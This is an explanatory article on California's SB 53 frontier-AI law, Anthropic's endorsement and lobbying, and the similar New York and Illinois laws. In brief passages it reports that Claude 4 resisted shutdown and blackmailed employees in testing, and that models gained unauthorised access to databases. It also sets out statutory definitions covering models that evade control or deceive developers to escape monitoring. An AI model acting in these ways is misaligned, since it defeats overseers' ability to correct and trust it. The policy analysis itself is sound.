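# Anthropic's endorsement of California SB 53 and its use as a template for other states

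## What SB 53 requires, and what Anthropic had asked for before it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Companies that train frontier models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish certain employees for raising concerns.

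Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is one of the developers Wiener had in mind. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, before any other large AI company, but said it would have preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations".

A few terms help explain that preference. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress barred states from regulating AI models, for example, California could no longer enforce SB 53. A federal floor lets states require more than federal law does, so if the national deadline for reporting accidents were 15 days, a state could still set a deadline of three. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules, so every state would have to accept the 15 days. A patchwork is a set of differing state laws that one company must obey at once, such as a 15-day deadline for reporting an accident in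 one state and a three-day deadline for reporting the same accident in another.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's part in it

In 2024 the California legislature passed an earlier, stricter bill by Wiener, SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a written safety and security protocol and let private auditors check their compliance. Developers could have shared liability for foreseeable harm, depending partly on the quality of their protocol. The state Attorney General could also have asked a court to step in before any harm occurred.

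Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would issue detailed guidance that the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought this was too rigid because researchers were still working out the best safety practices. It also objected to requiring cloud providers to check their customers, to short deadlines for reporting incidents, and to whistleblower protections that it thought could be abused.

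Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's requests, dropping the division and narrowing the enforcement powers. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's own version. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

The same letter sets out what Anthropic wanted from any law of this kind. Transparency came first, but Amodei warned that transparency alone would let a company publish a very weak safety plan and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. He also wanted stronger incentives, and suggested liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. He wrote that Congress might in theory be the best place to handle the subject, since the risks involve national security, but he doubted that it would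 act in time. Anthropic gave much the same reason for backing a state bill a year later.

Amodei recounted these months in December 2026, in a long post on X answering a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) contains a full Chinese translation of the post. By his account, Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and all of the large companies detested it. Anthropic, with about 500 staff, did not yet count as large. For several weeks he spent hours a day rereading the bill, sounding out other companies and studying the sceptics. He sketched several alternative designs himself and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to soften the industry's opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies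 still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic believed that further concessions would leave a bill not worth supporting. After the cautious letter, he telephoned the governor to repeat the company's position.

The two letters from 2024 support the outline of this account. Amodei is the only source for the talks with other companies and the telephone call, and he was defending his company when he described them. He also blames AI safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill and making it partisan, which in his view helped to build the coalition against regulation that Anthropic faced in 2025 and 2026. That claim is much harder to check, though he did not arrive at it entirely in hindsight. In August 2024 he had already attributed part of the opposition to supporters who noticed the bill's needless burdens too late. Amodei also recalls reading economic theory to see whether the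 charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes rules for its own advantage, held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI regulation makes almost no sense.

### The working group and its co-lead

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic welcomed the group's March 2025 draft report and its call for more openness about safety protocols. The final report followed on 17 June.

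The group recommended a principle it called "trust, but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill. Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gives the clearest picture of what that principle meant for legislation. Developers would write their own safety protocols, and the state would require them to disclose those protocols and report the worst incidents, so that outsiders could compare what developers did with what they had promised. Wiener said he had written SB 53 to fit the group's findings, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

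Cuéllar, a leader of the panel behind SB 53, later joined Anthropic, which is subject to the law. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the company keep to its public-benefit mission. He then left the Trust to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, leading its policy work and its dealings with governments worldwide. Anthropic listed the California working group among his credentials. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, a Reuters report (Dastin, 2026), dates this second appointment to 4 August 2026, more than thirteen months after the group's final report. The dates give no sign that he had a tie to Anthropic while he was advising the state.

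### The moratorium and the July 2025 proposal

While the working group was finishing its report, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Republicans had put the ban in President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". In The New York Times in June 2025, Amodei argued that ten years was too long for a technology moving this fast and that Congress should set a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban at the start of July. In his 2026 post, as 凤凰网科技 translates it, Amodei describes Anthropic's policy work in this period as mainly defensive, with large resources going into blocking several attempts to preempt state laws.

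On 7 July, days after the Senate vote, Anthropic published its own scheme in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The scheme resembles the national standard Amodei had called for, but Anthropic offered it for use at the "federal, state, or international level".

The proposal covers only the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic suggested identifying them by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or annual research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. It invited start-ups to comment on these figures.

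A covered company would have to write what Anthropic called a Secure Development Framework, explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks. Those risks would have to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models acting on their own against their developers' intentions. The company would post the framework on its website, with sensitive material redacted, and certify its compliance with the framework. With each new model, it would also publish a system card summarising the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards.

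The proposal would make it illegal only to lie about compliance with the framework. Anthropic reasoned that making this a clear legal violation would extend existing whistleblower protections to employees who exposed it. The proposal named no fine or enforcing agency. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. It thought the main benefit of a law would be to stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures later, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had frameworks of this sort.

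Two days later, Wiener announced an expanded SB 53. Until then, the bill had consisted of whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. He added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents, crediting the working group and the companies' voluntary commitments.

### The provisions of SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether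 to update these definitions.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
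- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

**Safety framework.** A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten matters. These include the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The legislature left the content to the developer, including how high to set the thresholds. The developer must review the framework at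 least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.

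AI companies often use their strongest models internally before selling them. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries stay confidential.

**Incidents.** All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also qualifies, even if it consists only of property damage above $1 billion.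 The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially greater catastrophic risk. The public will see only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027.

**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not silence or retaliate against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Late amendments narrowed "covered employee" to someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) is about those amendments. California's general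 whistleblower law still protects other staff.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but they are not subject to this fine.

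SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later that deals specifically with frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. Where federal law does not, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, and developers may then choose to follow it instead. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The option covers only incident reporting, so a federal transparency law that did not preempt SB 53 would not exempt developers from its framework and transparency report requirements.

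### How much the two texts share

| Duty | Anthropic's July 2025 proposal | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Largest developers; example figures of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety framework | Publish it and certify compliance | Publish it and comply with it |
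| Report on each new model | System card | Transparency report, which may be a system card |
| False statements | Illegal when about compliance with the framework | Illegal when about compliance or about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception |
| Whistleblowers | Existing protections | New protections for covered employees |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
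| Risks from internal use | No separate duty | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Fines | No amount given | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

SB 53 and Anthropic's earlier proposal both include the published framework, the report on each model and the ban on false statements. This overlap does not mean that Anthropic wrote SB 53, because both texts write into law what several leading companies were already doing or had promised to do. Anthropic compared its proposed framework to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The publishing duties therefore added little that was new for Anthropic, but the reports to the state and the fines went beyond its public proposal.

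Anthropic's proposal had broader coverage than SB 53. Its spending test could include a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which under SB 53 would not face the heavier duties or the fine until its revenue passed $500 million.

Neither text contains the stronger incentives that Amodei had asked for in 2024. SB 53 has no liability rule and no compulsory audit, and a developer need only describe how it uses outside assessors. The fine for breaking one's own framework gives published promises some force, but a company can limit its exposure by promising little, which is the weakness Amodei had pointed out to Newsom. In the 2026 post he wrote that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger text, which became one of the inputs to SB 53 before the bill's drafters compromised to get another large company to take a neutral position. If so, Anthropic asked for more in private than in its public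 proposal.

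## The endorsement of September 2025 and how it was read

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on Monday 8 September 2025, in the last week of the legislative session. Legislators had amended the bill heavily the previous Friday, and by the time of the endorsement it had lost several of the stronger provisions it contained in July. Newsom had not yet taken a position. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day.

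### The argument in the post

Anthropic preferred federal law but wrote that powerful AI would advance whether or not Washington had agreed on one. Its case for a state law rested on this timing. Anthropic did not say in the endorsement what should happen to SB 53 if Congress acted later, a question that caused much of the trouble in 2026.

Anthropic also preferred the bill's disclosure duties to the technical mandates it had seen in SB 1047. It and several competitors already disclosed most of what SB 53 would require, but Anthropic argued that as models grow more powerful, labs could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. A legal duty on all of them would remove any advantage from disclosing less.

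This was a forecast, and Anthropic gave no example of a lab that had cut back. It noted that its main rivals had adopted similar policies while competing hard. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* offers some support for the worry, reporting that AI companies sometimes fall behind on their own safety commitments.

SB 53 also does less about this problem than the post implies, because a company may still weaken its safety framework if it publishes the change. Anthropic described the law's effect more precisely that December, when it became the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that, according to Anthropic, companies' transparency commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly".

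Anthropic called SB 53 a strong foundation and asked for improvements in three areas:

- **The computing threshold.** Anthropic accepted 10^26 operations for now but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain how. More efficient training can produce a capable model with less computing. The latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, already fell below the line, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.
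- **More detail about tests.** Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more about their tests, evaluations and safeguards.
- **Rules that regulators can update.** Legislators had just moved in the opposite direction. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. The amended version only has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommendations.

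Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore outside audits, which they had also just removed.

### What Clark and Amodei added

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly argued on X that the industry would build powerful AI systems in the next few years and could not wait for the federal government. He wrote that Anthropic had long preferred a federal standard, but that without one the bill "creates a solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored".

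Clark did not specify who should use the blueprint, and he could have meant other states, Congress, or both. In its own post, Anthropic urged California to pass SB 53 and offered to work with policymakers in Washington and abroad on broader rules, but it did not use the word "blueprint" or ask other states to copy the bill. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* went further, reporting that Anthropic thought the bill could be a solid starting point for national rules. In the post, "starting point" describes only the computing threshold.

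Anthropic's later statements do not fill this gap. Wu reported that in December 2025 the company still wanted a national law. A year later, in the post that 凤凰网科技 translated, Amodei wrote that the passage of SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in several other states. That comes closer to treating SB 53 as a template, but he wanted those states to go further than California had.

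In an interview with KQED on the day of the endorsement, Amodei said that SB 53 balanced safety and progress, partly because it treated large and small companies differently, and that it could go further. He admitted to "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, which he had found too rigid.

He cited Anthropic's own testing as evidence that companies could afford disclosure. Researchers testing Claude 4 earlier that year had found it resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees, and Anthropic had kept growing while it ran such tests. He argued that other large companies could therefore do the same. One company's experience is weak evidence about the others, but SB 53's duties are light enough that cost was never the strongest objection to the bill.

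### The opposition

Anthropic was the only large AI company to support the bill publicly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom in August, urging him to avoid regulation that would drive start-ups out of California, though the letter did not name SB 53. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* adds that OpenAI wanted the state to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards, to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies".

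The letter's warning about start-ups had little to do with SB 53, because the bill's heavier duties fall only on large developers. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rudely dismissed the letter as misleading about the bill. The letter's request about other standards was more practical. SB 53 grants a small part of it by letting developers meet its incident-reporting requirement through federal rules, but not European ones.

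Shortly before Anthropic's endorsement, two executives at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in a blog post that many state AI bills risked violating the US Constitution's Commerce Clause. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, gave proposals in California and New York as examples. The clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have read it as limiting state laws that reach beyond a state's borders and obstruct that trade. Developers sell the same model nationwide, so any state that regulates how they manage a model's risks affects their business everywhere. This is a real difficulty for state AI laws, but Perault and Ramaswamy described a legal risk across many bills and did not show that SB 53 itself is unconstitutional.

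*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

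Some sceptics of the earlier bill, SB 1047, viewed SB 53 more favourably. Dean Ball, one of those sceptics and a former White House AI adviser, said SB 53's drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. In August, he thought the bill had a good chance of becoming law.

### A route to national rules

Several observers expected SB 53 to shape AI rules far outside California. They wrote about the law's likely effects and did not claim to know Anthropic's motives. If they were right, Anthropic could get much of the uniformity it wanted without waiting for Congress.

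Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53's influence would spread beyond California through the companies themselves, because most major developers operate in the state and are unlikely to keep different safety practices elsewhere. It calls SB 53 a template that could influence federal and international rules, and compares it to California's consumer privacy law.

Singer and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment, expected legislatures to play a larger part in spreading SB 53's approach. They wrote that many states wait for another state to set a precedent, then adapt its bills. New York's governor already had a similar bill on her desk, and a Republican in Michigan had introduced one that added outside audits. They thought a future Congress might also borrow from SB 53. The article discloses that Singer had been a lead writer of the California working group's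 report, so he was not a detached observer.

The Brookings argument is strongest for the publication of safety frameworks, because people in every state can read a framework once it is online. It is weaker for duties owed to a particular state, because a company can meet different reporting deadlines in different states without changing how it trains models. A company that wants one practice for the whole country will have to follow the strictest state, so SB 53 would remain the national standard only until another state passed something tougher.

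Relying on legislatures to copy a bill has a similar weakness, because they rarely copy one exactly. Michigan's bill, for example, already contained an audit requirement that California had dropped. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, also suggested that California and New York might be better placed to resist federal preemption if they aligned their rules. That would help states keep their powers, which is a different goal from replacing state rules with a national standard.

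Newsom hoped to influence Washington. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as further proof of the state's leadership, and in his signing statement he wrote of pressing the federal government to act on national standards. Anthropic had asked for federal action more directly, by publishing a proposal in July. Its endorsement is consistent with a strategy of building national rules by starting in California, but equally consistent with the reason Anthropic gave, that a state law was better than nothing while Congress delayed.

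### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also held it mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups. Sacks was reacting to an essay by Clark about the dangers of AI, and his complaint covered all of Anthropic's policy work, including its support for state laws.

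There is some basis for suspicion. SB 53 turned practices that Anthropic already followed into duties for its rivals, so Anthropic had less to change than a company with weaker disclosure. A company that sells itself partly on safety may also gain when the law makes its competitors' safety practices easier to compare.

The law does little to shield Anthropic from smaller competitors. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies above the law's thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Smaller developers have only light duties and do not face the fines. A captured regulator usually keeps out small challengers, but the other four companies are large, and none of them joined Anthropic in backing the bill.

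Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance that policy should maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. He also described start-ups as important customers, which would give Anthropic a commercial reason not to harm them. He pointed to SB 53's revenue exemption as well. In September, he had told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

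The exemption is good evidence of what SB 53 does, but somewhat weaker evidence of what Anthropic wanted. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in late amendments to meet opponents' objections. Anthropic had suggested the lower figure in its July proposal, though that would still have exempted most start-ups.

Sacks could still argue that the costs spread indirectly. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors feared higher costs for their companies if customers and funders came to expect the same safety paperwork from everyone. Other investors saw good governance as a sign of a mature company. The higher costs would be a real burden, but that is very different from a scheme to keep competitors out of the market.

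The dispute continued after SB 53. In August 2026, Sacks made another attack, comparing Amodei's aims to the state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), who covered the attack in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, countered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### The charge that Anthropic backed a weakened bill

Critics who wanted stricter rules had almost the opposite complaint. By the time Anthropic endorsed SB 53, legislators had removed or softened many of its stronger provisions. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes and explains that legislators made them to address opponents' concerns. With details from the San Francisco Public Press, the main ones were these:

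| Provision | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Reportable if it could create safety risks | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
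| Whistleblower protections | Included contractors | Exclude contractors |
| Deaths in the definition of catastrophic risk | 100 | 50 |

The final change made the bill stricter, since it brought smaller disasters within the definition. Almost everything else favoured developers.

The loss of audits probably matters most. The working group had recommended outside checks on companies' safety practices. Without them, much depends on employees who speak out, but Winshell reported that legislators narrowed the whistleblower protections too. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets from their published frameworks and gives the state no right to see what they removed.

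The change to incident reporting has a similar drawback. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who steals a model's weights can train away its safeguards. If developers need to report a theft only after somebody gets hurt, the state may learn of it too late to prevent the harm.

The San Francisco Public Press was less careful about the fine, dividing the $1 million maximum by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. SB 53 applies the fine to each violation, not each death, and one disaster could involve several violations. The reduction is still steep for companies of this size. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, thought that even a low fine gave companies some reason to comply.

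Nobody took public responsibility for the cuts. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details, and his staff declined to explain who had asked for particular edits. His communications director, Erik Mebust, said the amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. His account shows that Anthropic was involved in the drafting, but not whether it asked for or resisted any of these changes. KQED's headline reflects how the result looked from outside: *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

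Amodei rejected the criticism in his December 2026 post. In 凤凰网科技's translation, he says that people who accuse Anthropic of supporting a weak, watered-down law misunderstand what was possible. He cites the stronger draft and the compromise over another company's neutrality as evidence that Anthropic sought the strongest bill it could get. He adds that Anthropic made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning.

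The last of these claims is easy to confirm. Anthropic asked for improvements when it endorsed the bill, and Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further. The political explanation is also plausible. KQED linked to a Politico article from early September about Wiener amending the bill with apparent input from OpenAI and others, and Newsom had vetoed the previous bill after fierce industry opposition. Amodei did not name the company whose neutrality was at stake.

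His account of the stronger draft is harder to assess because he did not describe what was in it. Anthropic's public proposal of July 2025 contained neither audits nor a specific fine, so on those points the July version of SB 53 was stricter than what Anthropic was publicly asking for. Elsewhere in the same post, Amodei insists that Anthropic has always advocated exactly what it publishes. That is hard to reconcile with a private draft that went further, unless the draft was stronger only in ways the July proposal also covered.

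Supporters of SB 53 had a defence that did not depend on Anthropic's conduct. Woodside called transparency rules "evidence-generating policy", arguing that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so legislators should first require the information they need to write better laws. This is a reason to accept a modest bill as a first step, but it also makes the loss of incident reports more serious, since reports of near misses are some of the evidence later legislators would want.

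Audits returned to the agenda in other states. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that Illinois legislators had added an independent auditor to ideas from California and New York. A Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluators put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

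## What other states copied, and what Anthropic backed there

### Anthropic's compliance plan and the law's first year

On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the safety framework that the law requires. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how the company reduces these risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

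Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a separate, voluntary document. It describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. SB 53 fines large developers that violate their own frameworks, but Anthropic would probably not face that fine for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply. Anthropic can therefore promise more in the voluntary policy at little legal risk, but the state has less power to hold it to those promises.

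In the same announcement, Anthropic again asked for a federal transparency law, this time "to ensure consistency across the country". It also summarized its July proposal, which would have outlawed lying about compliance, and added a ban on punishing employees who raise concerns about violations.

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53. It reports that several risks have moved from hypothetical to documented since the law passed. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step, but California has yet to work out how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort information about incidents. The state also needs more capacity for outside evaluation and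 a plan for AI systems that automate AI research.

Little public evidence exists yet on whether the law has made anyone safer, since the state's first incident totals are not due until 2027. Some of the Carnegie writers, including Singer and Cuéllar, were also judging an approach they had helped to design. Cuéllar finished his part before he moved to Anthropic. Another author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

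### New York's rewritten bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. The bill was tougher than California's law in several ways. It would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered developers based on how much they spent on computing, and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives the threshold as $100 million.

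Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she treated this as her best offer, and the legislators refused to weaken their bill that much. The two sides eventually agreed that she would sign the original bill and the legislature would amend it the following year. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

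The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and its computing and revenue thresholds. The sponsors lost the spending test, the ban on unsafe releases and nine-tenths of the maximum fines, but secured a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

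They also changed two words in the duty to publish a framework. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each of ten matters in California, and describe in detail how it "handles" them in New York. The ten matters are the same, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the framework requirements as identical, but New York's office could use its rulemaking power to demand more specific frameworks than California does. New York also left out SB 53's whistleblower protections.

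Hochul said the act created "a unified benchmark" with California. Bores said it proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had claimed. Both descriptions are fair, since New York copied most of SB 53's text and tightened a few parts.

OpenAI and Anthropic held similar positions at this stage, and both supported the final act. Chris Lehane of OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Sarah Heck of Anthropic said that the two state laws should inspire Congress (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*).

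### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act repeats SB 53's main definitions and its ten framework topics nearly verbatim. It takes the 72-hour deadline and the higher fines for repeat violations from New York, and it includes whistleblower protections like California's.

Its main addition is a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. A large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. This partly fixes SB 53's weakness on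 redactions, but Illinois officials still have no right to see what a company has removed.

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the audit premature, because no certified auditors or agreed safety standards existed. A representative of TechNet, another trade group, told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

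*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. It adds that the audit is modest, since the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework and does not judge whether the framework is good enough. That answers much of the complaint about subjectivity, but it also limits what the audit can achieve. Some frameworks contain promises that no auditor could find a company had broken, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything in its plan, pass the audit and still release a risky model. He wanted outside evaluation of the models themselves to come next.

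Anthropic told reporters that it was the first AI lab to support SB 315, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI endorsed it later. Anthropic also sent representatives to the signing. In December 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed Anthropic had played a key role in achieving the strongest law in the country, 凤凰网科技 reported. Anthropic's early support may well have helped legislators answer the trade groups. But OpenAI also backed the bill, advocates such as Wisor worked on its content, and the House passed it 110 to 0, so it is hard to show that any one company's support was decisive.

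In describing the purpose of Illinois's SB 315, OpenAI stressed alignment between the states, while Anthropic invited other states to add to it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks" that would set a national direction. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that the bill would help establish a "baseline" for every leading developer. He told the Daily Herald in a statement that Illinois had "set a new standard" and that he hoped other states and the federal government would build on it.

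### The three laws side by side

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
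| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
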